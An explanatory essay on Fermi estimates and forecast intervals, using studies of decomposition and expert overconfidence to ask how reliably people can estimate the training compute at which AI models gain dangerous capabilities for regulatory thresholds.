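# Fermi estimates of the compute and data behind dangerous AI capabilities, and how wide the forecasts should be

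## What is being estimated, and what makes an interval reliable

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers can count before anyone uses the model. A compute threshold is an amount of training arithmetic above which a law or agreement places duties on a model's developer, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for hazards. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds as an easy initial filter for picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. But choosing a good threshold depends on how much compute a model needs before it can help to cause serious harm, and nobody can look that up.

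### Estimating by factors

A Fermi estimate is a rough estimate of an unknown quantity, made by splitting it into factors that are easier to judge and combining them. The splitting is called decomposition. The alternative is a direct guess at the whole quantity, without stated factors.

The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who used to ask students how many piano tuners work in Chicago. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* works through this estimate. Chicago has about 3 million people, or 750,000 families if each has four members. If one family in five owns a piano, the city has 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, services 1,000 in a fifty-week year. If each piano needs one tuning a year, the city needs 150,000 ÷ 1,000 = 150 tuners.

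Other estimates include 62.5 tuners, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in *Upgrading Your Vision*, and about 34, from the mathematics magazine *Plus*.

| | People | Pianos | Tunings per tuner per year | Tuners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 3 million | 150,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Tetlock and Gardner | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 800 | 62.5 |
| Plus | 2.7 million | 33,750 | 1,000 | 34 |

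Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the column for pianos. NASA assumed that one family in five has a piano and Plus assumed one in twenty, while the other inputs barely differ. For Tetlock and Gardner, much of the method's appeal is that other people can inspect the guesses. For the actual number of tuners, they report that the psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates. All three answers are probably right to within a factor of two or three.

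Textbook examples that come out close to the true answer are weaker evidence for the method than they look. Muehlhauser, in *Fermi Estimates* (2013), suspects that many were reworked after their writers looked up the answer. He therefore published four estimates that he made before looking up the answers, and all four final answers fell within a factor of ten of the best available figure. One needed a second attempt because the first implied that Americans buy a billion new cars a year.

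Fermi's own most famous estimate concerned the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. In the memorandum that Atomic Archive reproduces as *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, Fermi describes dropping small pieces of paper as the blast wave went by. They shifted about 2½ metres, which Fermi took to mean an explosion equal to 10,000 tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons. The modern value, from Selby and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, is 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. Fermi was low by a factor of about 2.5. (The official yield was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963, as Hutterer (2022) recounts in *Revising Trinity*, so even the answer used to mark Fermi's work has risen by a third.)

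Fermi left no account of his reasoning. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs it as a decomposition. The distance the paper shifted gives the speed of the air, which in turn gives the energy in the blast wave, about 1.5 kilotons. Theory known at Los Alamos implied that a blast wave that weak still carries about 15% of the bomb's energy, so dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives a yield of about 10 kilotons.

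Fermi's colleagues had meanwhile made direct guesses. The National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* describe a betting pool that ran from 0 to 18,000 tons, with perhaps one entry at 50,000. James Conant, the science administrator who wrote the notes, privately favoured 4,400. Fermi had a measurement of the explosion and the bettors had none, so the comparison does not show that decomposition works better than direct guessing. The physicist I. I. Rabi, who had picked 18,000, also came closer than Fermi did.

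### Operations, and factors of ten

The compute used to train an AI is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week by Heim and Koessler's calculation.

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, and for ordinary language models a short rule approximates it:

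C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

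The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred A100 chips running at full speed would take about four weeks to do this much computation. This small Fermi estimate is a good one because the developer knows both the parameter count and the token count. The Commission expects developers' estimates for their own models to be accurate to within 30%.

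Nobody can get the error down to near 30% when estimating for a capability that no model has yet shown, so estimators measure their errors in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An estimate of 10²⁵ is one order of magnitude too low if the true value is 10²⁶. A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude, and Fermi's error at Trinity was 0.4.

Measuring error by subtracting the true value from the estimate would treat the two directions of error unequally. An estimate ten times too high misses by nine times the true value, while one ten times too low misses by only nine tenths of it, though both are equally bad. The same problem arises in choosing the middle of a range. Muehlhauser uses the example of a 15-year-old's daily television time, which surely lies between 2 and 400 minutes. The ordinary average of those bounds, 201 minutes, is about half the upper bound but about a hundred times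 the lower one. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 28 minutes, a factor of about 14 from each bound.

Counting in factors of ten also shows how errors build up when an estimator multiplies several guesses together. Suppose there are nine guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some are high and some are low, so they partly cancel. The typical error in orders of magnitude then grows only with the square root of the number of guesses, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2³, or 8. If all nine errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude. How much it helps to break an estimate into parts depends a good deal on which case is closer to the truth, and an estimator whose guesses all rest on the same optimistic view of AI is closer to the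 second.

### Intervals and three ways they fail

A single number doesn't show any of this, so careful estimators give a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Tetlock and Gardner, unsure of Chicago's population, gave a range of 1.5 to 3.5 million. A web search by Plus gave 2.7 million, which is within that range.

A single hit or miss proves little about whether an estimator is reliable, since a sound 90% interval should miss one time in ten. The test is the hit rate, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. If someone gives a hundred 90% intervals and only sixty contain the true value, the intervals are too narrow and the estimator is overconfident. The AI forecasts that can be checked today come in small batches, which are weaker evidence. Even a perfectly calibrated estimator who states ten independent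 90% intervals has a 7% chance of missing three or more.

An estimator can also get a high hit rate dishonestly, by saying that every capability needs between 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The philosophers Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, describe all guessing as a trade between the probability that a guess is true and its specificity, the number of possible answers it rules out. On their account, a guess is permissible if no other guess does at least as well on both counts and better on one. Many guesses meet this condition, from narrow and risky to wide and safe. An estimator can't choose among them by probability alone, so the level of confidence to aim for depends on what the recipient needs the interval for.

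When an interval does miss, the reason matters, because the remedies differ.

The interval may simply be too narrow. Suppose Fermi had reported 5 to 20 kilotons, a factor of two either way. The modern figure falls outside that range, but a factor of three either way would have included it, so widening the interval would have been enough to fix the error.

An interval may instead be centred in the wrong place. Muehlhauser's failed car estimate started from dealerships, and so needed the number of towns with at least 10,000 people in an average American county. Muehlhauser was "pretty sure" that it lay between 10 and 5,000, a wide range of 2.7 orders of magnitude. But even if all 300 million Americans lived in such towns, there could be at most 30,000 of them, or 12 for each of the 2,500 counties in the estimate. The true average almost certainly lies below the bottom of the range. Shifting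 the range down would have been better than stretching it equally in both directions, which would eventually have reached the true average but also added thousands of impossible values at the top.

The model may also be wrong, either because the factors do not combine as the estimator supposes or because one of them comes from a faulty theory. In Katz's example, an early computer calculation, which may not have existed by July 1945, implied that only 1.6% of the bomb's energy would remain in so weak a blast wave. Combined with the measured shift of the same scraps of paper, that figure gives an impossible yield of 90 kilotons. An error of half a metre in measuring the shift would have changed the answer only to about 58 or 130 kilotons. An interval based on the measurement error would therefore have excluded the true yield, because the mistake was in the 1.6% figure, which the estimator had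 no reason to doubt.

All three look the same to an observer, who sees only that the true value is outside the range. Even Fermi's real estimate, which was off by a factor of 2.5, could reflect either ordinary imprecision or a bias in the method. Part of the bomb's energy left as radiation and did not move the paper he dropped, so an estimate from the blast alone tends to be too low.

### Why a capability has no single price in compute

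A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Testers look for one by giving a model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and recording which ones it completes. For cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a suite of short hacking challenges and longer exercises on simulated networks. It summarizes the results on the short challenges as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

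That result depends heavily on how much compute the testers let the model use during the test. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), one recent model had a horizon of around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A model's training compute is the same at every token budget, so whether it was enough for the capability depends on the budget used in the test. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

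The training side is not fixed either. The compute needed for a given capability falls from year to year as methods improve. Data also matters, because C ≈ 6ND does not determine how a developer divides compute between a bigger model and more text. Two models in the European Commission's guidelines used similar amounts of compute, 1.3 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but one has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, while the other has 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens. The formula does not imply that they can do the same things, and it does not account for the quality of the text.

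A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and is then trained further. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the standard measure of pretraining, the model's error in predicting text, does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning. Yet models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during that later stage. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning, a common change of this kind, usually used about 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler would leave later training out when counting compute toward a threshold, while the Commission includes it. Two people can therefore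 disagree about "the compute needed" for a capability simply because they count different stages of training.

So the question can be answered only after specifying which year's methods are used, what data, how much later training, and what budget for running the model. Each condition is a natural place to split the problem, but each also adds an uncertain number. Heim and Koessler explain that a threshold set too low catches harmless models, while one set too high misses dangerous ones.

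Someone advising a government on where to put that line needs to know whether decomposition gives a more reliable answer than an expert's direct guess. They also need to know how wide an interval estimators should report, since those using either method tend to be overconfident.

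## Experiments comparing decomposed estimates with direct guesses

To compare the two methods, psychologists pick a quantity whose true value they can look up. They ask some people to estimate it directly and others to estimate only its factors, calculate the second group's answers from those factors, and see which group comes closer to the true value. They usually score an answer by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger.

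### Large numbers that nobody knows

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested decomposition on 151 business students. The five questions ranged from easy to hard: the number of American families, high-school dropouts in a year, packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year, pounds of tobacco produced in a year, and postcards that Philadelphia students sent in to win a rock concert for their school. For the film question, students given the decomposed form estimated the US population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of film that was colour.

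Decomposition gave a smaller median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and did very slightly worse in one. The size of the improvement varied widely. For the tobacco question, the median error fell from 103 to 2.1 in one group of students but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another. Across all groups, 64% of the direct guesses about tobacco were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed estimates. Estimates of the number of families had almost no room to improve, because the direct guesses were typically within a factor of 1.4 already.

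The true number of postcards was 66.5 million. Direct guesses were typically off by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another, and decomposition reduced these errors only to 148 and 185. The decomposition multiplied the population of the Philadelphia area, the share of people in high school, the share of students who took part and the average number of cards per participant. Most of the surprise probably came from the number of cards per participant, which was no easier to guess on its own.

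The researchers chose the factors for the students. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own factors did worse on both problems than 11 who were given a list, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. People who forecast the compute behind a capability have to devise their own factors, so the main results may overstate how well the method would work for them.

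MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helps only when the answer is both extreme and uncertain. They first reexamined older data. Decomposition had cut the typical error from 99 to 3.0 on six very large, uncertain quantities from a 1988 study, but had raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed. They then ran an experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and counted a value as extreme if it had at least seven digits.

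| Problem | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
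| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production (bushels per year) | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error on the six large quantities by a median factor of about 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, which overstates it. They subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78, but the natural way to compare ratios is to divide them. A 4-fold gain is still large for a few minutes' work, though it was uneven across problems. The error on car accidents shrank 50-fold, while the error on *TV Guide* grew. Only three of the six differences were statistically significant, all in favour of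 decomposition.

On the four small quantities, nearly all the harm from decomposition came from the immigrants and the bank failures. Both decompositions included the US population, so people estimating a number in the thousands had to start from hundreds of millions and guess what tiny fraction to take. Many also did not know the population, and in the immigrants problem the median guess at it was off by a factor of 1.97. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) avoided this difficulty in *Divide and Conquer?* by telling people the population.

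For six of the problems, MacGregor and Armstrong also checked whether people agreed more closely about the parts than about the whole. They did for wheat, where decomposition worked well, and for the coin and the presidents, where the direct guesses were already good. They did not for *TV Guide*, the immigrants or the bank failures, and decomposition made the estimates worse for all three. In this small sample, closer agreement about the parts predicts success better than the number of digits in the answer.

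### Harder tests of the method

One person's first guess is a weak baseline for testing decomposition. The online essay *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found only a few experiments in which a control group made the same forecasts without decomposing them. One reader commented on the essay that people who fill in six factors also think for longer, so the gain may come from the extra effort.

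*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people in online chatrooms. Groups of four had up to five minutes to agree on an answer to each general-knowledge question. The researchers told half of the groups to break the question into parts and the other half to pool their members' initial guesses, which is a stronger method than guessing alone because individual errors partly cancel. The decomposing groups came slightly closer to the truth, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.61) includes zero, although a rank-based test just reached significance (p = 0.039). The agreed answer was more accurate than 73% of the members' initial guesses in the decomposing groups and 63% in the others.

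The effect may be modest partly because the researchers discarded answers far from the median. In the older experiments, decomposition helped most by preventing very large errors.

In another of their experiments, all 160 people had to decompose their estimates, 80 in groups of four and 80 alone. The groups reduced their errors more, by 0.58 standard deviations. They also used more phrases such as "too much" and "too little", and people whose conversations contained more of them made smaller errors afterwards. Writing out the factors seems to give colleagues something to correct.

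Decomposed estimates give reviewers less to correct than one might hope. For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen (2004) filmed seven teams of professionals at a consultancy as they estimated the hours needed for two real software projects. Jørgensen's later analysis of the same recordings, *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, found that in about 80% of the moments when a team settled on a number, nobody gave any reasoning for it. A reviewer could see how a team had divided up the work but not why it gave one part 40 hours instead of 80.

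Each of these teams estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up its activities. Decomposition again did better, with an average error of 23% against 45% on one project and 31% against 55% on the other. The comparison is rough because the teams had more practice with decomposition and got 90 minutes for it instead of 60. An earlier study of software professionals, which Jørgensen cites, found the opposite. A direct guess can also be very good when the estimator knows a close precedent. Two teams estimating a whole project remembered similar projects and how long those had taken, and both came within 12% of the truth. The teams that remembered no such projects had errors between 25% and 109%.

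### How errors in the factors combine

Errors in the factors partly cancel if they are independent and compound if they all point the same way. In many estimates, the errors are partly correlated.

Suppose that an estimator multiplies four factors and gives each a 90% interval that reaches a factor of 3 either way. On a scale of orders of magnitude, multiplication becomes addition, so the error of the product is the sum of the errors of the factors. Let *sd* be the standard deviation of each factor's error on that scale, *n* the number of factors and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two factors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum has two parts. The factors' own variances contribute n × sd², and the links between each factor and the n − 1 others contribute n(n − 1) × ρ × sd². Taking the square root gives the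 standard deviation of the product's error:

sd × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, a 90% interval always extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so its width grows by the same multiplier as the standard deviation. With four factors, that multiplier is √(4 + 12ρ), and the product's interval extends by a factor of 3^√(4 + 12ρ) either way.

| Correlation (ρ) | Multiplier | Product's 90% interval, either way | Full width in orders of magnitude |
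|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | factor of 9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | factor of about 32 | 3.0 |
| 1 | √16 = 4 | factor of 81 | 3.8 |

Whether splitting an estimate into factors improves it depends on how correlated the factors' errors are. Suppose an expert's direct guess would be accurate to within a factor of 30 either way. An estimate built from four factors with independent errors would be considerably more accurate. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be no more accurate than the direct guess, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would be less accurate.

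Some evidence suggests that purely random errors cancel. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports experiments in which business students judged the probabilities of answers to 32 general-knowledge questions, then judged them again later. Their judgments were more consistent and more accurate when they assessed conditional probabilities separately than when they judged each probability directly. But repeating a question reveals only errors that change between occasions, so it does not reveal errors that come from a person's whole outlook.

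One of Jørgensen's teams shows how such an error can get into every part. Before splitting up a project, the team's two members remarked that it felt like more than 2,000 hours of work. They then estimated it activity by activity and arrived at 1,168 hours, which both still thought was too low. The project actually took 766 hours. Jørgensen suspects that the first number raised the later ones, in which case the estimates for the parts were not independent.

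An estimator who assumes independence can also narrow an interval without learning anything. Suppose the estimator splits each of the four factors into two and divides its uncertainty equally between them, so that each of the eight new factors is good to within a factor of √3, or about 1.7, either way. Treating all eight errors as independent shrinks the product's interval from a factor of 9 to a factor of 4.7, but only because the estimator has added four more assumptions that errors will cancel.

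The formula also covers only the factors on the list. The 1975 tobacco question covered how much Americans smoked and chewed and what share of the crop was exported, but not imported leaf or stocks carried over from earlier years. Those omissions may not have mattered much, but in a compute estimate a missing factor can matter more than all the others. Forgetting the estimated 5- to 20-fold benefit of changes made after pretraining could make an estimate of the training compute needed for a capability too high by that much. If the omitted factor is 10, the true value lies outside an interval of a factor of 9 even when all four listed factors are exactly right.

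### Better estimates, but not better intervals

A method can bring estimates closer to the truth without making people better at judging how far off they are. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, the middle half of the direct guesses about car accidents ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, while the true figure was 24.1 million. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million. This range included the true figure but spanned 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.2 for the direct guesses, so closer agreement was not a sign of accuracy here.

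MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people for the probability that each answer was within 10% of the truth. People who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. Those who decomposed expected 32.6%, but only 9.0% were. The gap was slightly smaller for those who decomposed, but only because they were less confident, as their share of close answers was no higher.

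*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) provides the clearest evidence on intervals. In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to complete software projects and their separate subtasks, giving a distribution of possible times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of these distributions, where only about 2% should have fallen. Splitting the work into subtasks did not correct the narrowness of the distributions in either experiment. Training in estimation and changes to the wording and order of the questions did not help either. According to Jørgensen's summary, decomposition did improve the accuracy of the central estimates in one of the experiments.

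Other studies also found that decomposition had little or no effect on how often people's ranges contained the true value. In Jørgensen's own study, the teams gave ranges that they thought had, on average, an 86% chance of containing the true number of hours. The hit rate was 43% both for whole projects and for projects split into activities. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as brain weight and lifespan, with 90% intervals. They told some of them to estimate two similar animals first and work from those, which is a looser kind of decomposition than multiplying factors. Hit rates were between about 30% and 35% whatever the instructions.

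Splitting an estimate into factors does little to improve its interval, probably because people who state intervals that are too narrow for a whole quantity also do so for its parts, and multiplying the parts carries the error into the product. Suppose an estimator thinks each of the four factors is good to within a factor of 3, but each is really good only to within a factor of 9, which is twice as wide on a log scale. If the errors are independent, the product's interval should extend a factor of 81 either way, not the 9 the estimator would calculate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it should extend a factor of about 1,000.

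In Connolly and Dean's experiments, the students' distributions did become significantly less narrow when the researchers used a procedure designed to draw out generous upper and lower limits. An estimator can use this procedure with or without decomposition.

### Which conditions a compute estimate meets

The compute behind a dangerous capability is an extreme and uncertain quantity, so on this count the case for decomposition looks strong. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, has 26 digits, and nobody has an everyday sense of a number that large.

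For a finished model, the parts are often easier to judge than the whole, because chip speeds are published and developers know the parameters and training tokens of their own models. For a capability that no model has shown, at least one factor must be an estimate of how much more training is needed before the ability appears. Like the number of postcards per participant, that factor contains most of the uncertainty, and listing it separately does not remove any. The estimator should put most of the effort there, since precision in the other factors does not make the whole estimate precise.

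Independence is the condition a compute estimate is least likely to meet. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will tend to think that a capability needs little extra scale, that better methods will soon reduce the compute required, and that later training will add a good deal. All three beliefs lower the estimate, and if the outlook is mistaken, all three are wrong in the same direction. Nobody has measured the correlation for such judgments, but zero is hard to defend, and an estimator who multiplies the factors' ranges as if they were independent has assumed it, perhaps without noticing. The handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied factors are especially sensitive to correlated errors, and recommends splitting the same quantity in several ways and reconciling the results. That can expose a missing factor, but if one person makes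 every version, the same outlook may influence them all.

The direct guesses in these experiments also came mostly from students and members of the public, who had little to go on. An AI researcher knows roughly how much compute recent models used and what they can do. If a capability is a small step beyond an already tested model, the researcher has a close precedent, like the two software teams that remembered a similar project, and a direct guess may do just as well as decomposition. Decomposition is more useful for a capability several steps away, where there is no close precedent. Even there, the experiments support more trust in the middle of the estimate but give no reason to report a narrower interval around it.

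## How often intervals from experts and language models contain the truth

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. Jørgensen's software teams, at 43%, were within this range, and so were Connolly and Dean's students.

### What expertise changes

Most of these experiments asked students about things they had no reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. To test whether knowledge helps, McKenzie and colleagues recruited 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of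 their 40 intervals to miss the true answer.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Hit rate on quantities | 43% | 36% |
| Hit rate that other students expected, on percentages | 75% | 48% |

The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth. But on questions about percentages they also gave narrower intervals, so their intervals contained the truth barely more often. On questions about quantities, their intervals were no narrower and contained the truth slightly more often.

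That lead arose mainly because the students did poorly on questions about the IT industry, where the true values averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for questions about the university. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to make intervals wide enough when the numbers are so large. If so, people who do not routinely think in factors of ten may also make their intervals for compute too narrow.

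The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which 136 other students predicted the results of the first. They were roughly right about novices but greatly overestimated how often experts' intervals would contain the truth. A policymaker who shares their expectation will treat an expert's 90% interval as fairly reliable when its chance of containing the truth is closer to 50%.

Professionals have done little better in their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of people in advertising, petroleum and money management, whose 90% and 95% intervals mostly contained the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. In another study, experts and well-informed novices forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and both groups' 90% intervals contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances were a partial exception, with 98%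 intervals that contained the true balance 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not explain the result.

Individual experts also differ widely from the average. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, reports that some experts' 90% intervals contain the truth less than 10% of the time, while others' are fully reliable. It also reports that giving more weight to experts with good past performance improves the combined forecast. Weighting experts this way requires a record of forecasts with known outcomes, which few people who estimate the compute behind dangerous capabilities have.

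### Erratic widths and narrow widths

A low hit rate does not prove that someone's intervals are too narrow on average. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and that an estimator's 90% intervals have the right average width, but half of them are 50% too narrow and the other half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones will contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones nearly 99%, for an overall hit rate of 79%. The overall rate falls below 90% because widening a 90% interval can add at most 10 percentage points to its hit rate, while halving its width removes 31.

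To separate the two causes, Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared how far off a person's estimates would be on average if the stated intervals were correct with how far off they actually were. The ratio of expected to actual error falls below 1 if the intervals are truly too narrow, but stays close to 1 if their widths are merely erratic, because the wide and narrow intervals offset each other in the expected average.

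The intervals missed the truth mainly because they were too narrow, though erratic widths caused some of the misses. In some cases the intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. An adviser can correct general narrowness by widening every interval, but this won't show which of an erratic estimator's intervals need widening most.

### Forecasts of the economy and of technology

Forecasting is harder than answering quiz questions because conditions can change before the answer is known. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional economists for the probability that growth and other indicators will fall within each of several ranges. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports an analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968. Despite their experience, training and regular feedback, the economists were on average 53%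 confident and were right 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

The length of the forecast also matters. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the uncertainty reported by forecasters in the same survey with the size of their errors. The two match for forecasts up to a year ahead but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), which covers this work, suggests that forecasters underestimate how much underlying conditions can change over a long period. An estimate of the compute needed for a capability that is years away is also a long-range forecast, the kind for which these forecasters misjudged their uncertainty.

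Technology forecasts are a closer precedent. Researchers who reviewed expert forecasts of technology cost and performance found that many were inaccurate and seriously overconfident. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for energy technologies from experts and statistical models with the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the observed costs more often, and their central values were closer. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

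Nearly all the forecasts in that comparison, from experts and models alike, also underestimated progress, so their errors came partly from where the ranges were centered. If AI forecasters also underestimate progress, their estimates of the compute needed for a capability will tend to be too high.

One way around the problem is to ask experts about something they can judge better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then match those ratings to cost records from similar technologies. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Overlap is a more lenient test than a hit rate, but the width of the ranges at least comes from data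 instead of from the expert's sense of certainty.

Another proposal is that people who collect forecasts go back and forth between technical specialists and people who know about policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider intervals than those who received no help. Widening is the right direction if forecasters' intervals start out too narrow. For AI, such a briefing might cover chip export rules or a developer's reasons to withhold a model, which specialists in training methods could easily leave out.

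### Changing the question

People's intervals depend heavily on how someone asks for them. In one experiment, when people gave an 80% interval as a single range, it contained the truth 39% of the time. Other people first gave a number they were 90% sure was too low, then a number they were 90% sure was too high. Those two numbers also form an 80% interval, and it contained the truth 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman suggest that setting each bound separately makes people search their knowledge twice and find a wider range of evidence.

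Judging an interval is also easier than producing one. People shown another participant's 90% interval give it less than a 90% chance of containing the answer. A method from 2004 uses this by showing people an interval, asking how likely it is to contain the answer, and widening or narrowing it until the stated probability reaches the target. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports that this method reduced overconfidence, but that people went back to narrow intervals as soon as they returned to the ordinary format.

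Haran and colleagues went further and made people consider every possible answer. Their method, called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), divides the whole range of outcomes into bins, and people assign each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. The researcher then calculates the interval. Suppose someone considers how much training compute a capability needs and gives these answers:

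| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 8% |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 45% |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 30% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 12% |
| 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 5% |

The calculation of the 90% interval starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring bins, which gives 45 + 30 + 12 = 87%. The remaining 3% comes from the more likely of the two adjacent bins, which holds 8%. The interval therefore includes three eighths of that bin and runs from about 10²⁴·⁶ to 10²⁸, or 3.4 orders of magnitude.

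In the first experiment, 103 people forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead in several formats. Their SPIES intervals contained the true temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary 90% intervals. Asking for the two bounds separately also gave 74%. In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, SPIES intervals contained the truth 74% of the time and ordinary intervals only 29%. The gap between formats is convincing, but the percentages themselves are less so, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting much the same temperature and an unusually warm spell could have made nearly all of them wrong together.

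Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wider intervals were partly an artefact of the format, because people given a row of bins may feel they should put something in each, even those they consider impossible. In ten studies, they had people predict football results or other participants' preferences, and some then filled in a full distribution. Everyone was asked in the same way how sure they were of their original prediction. Those who had filled in the distribution were usually more confident than the rest, and it seems that going through the possibilities had persuaded them that their prediction was right.

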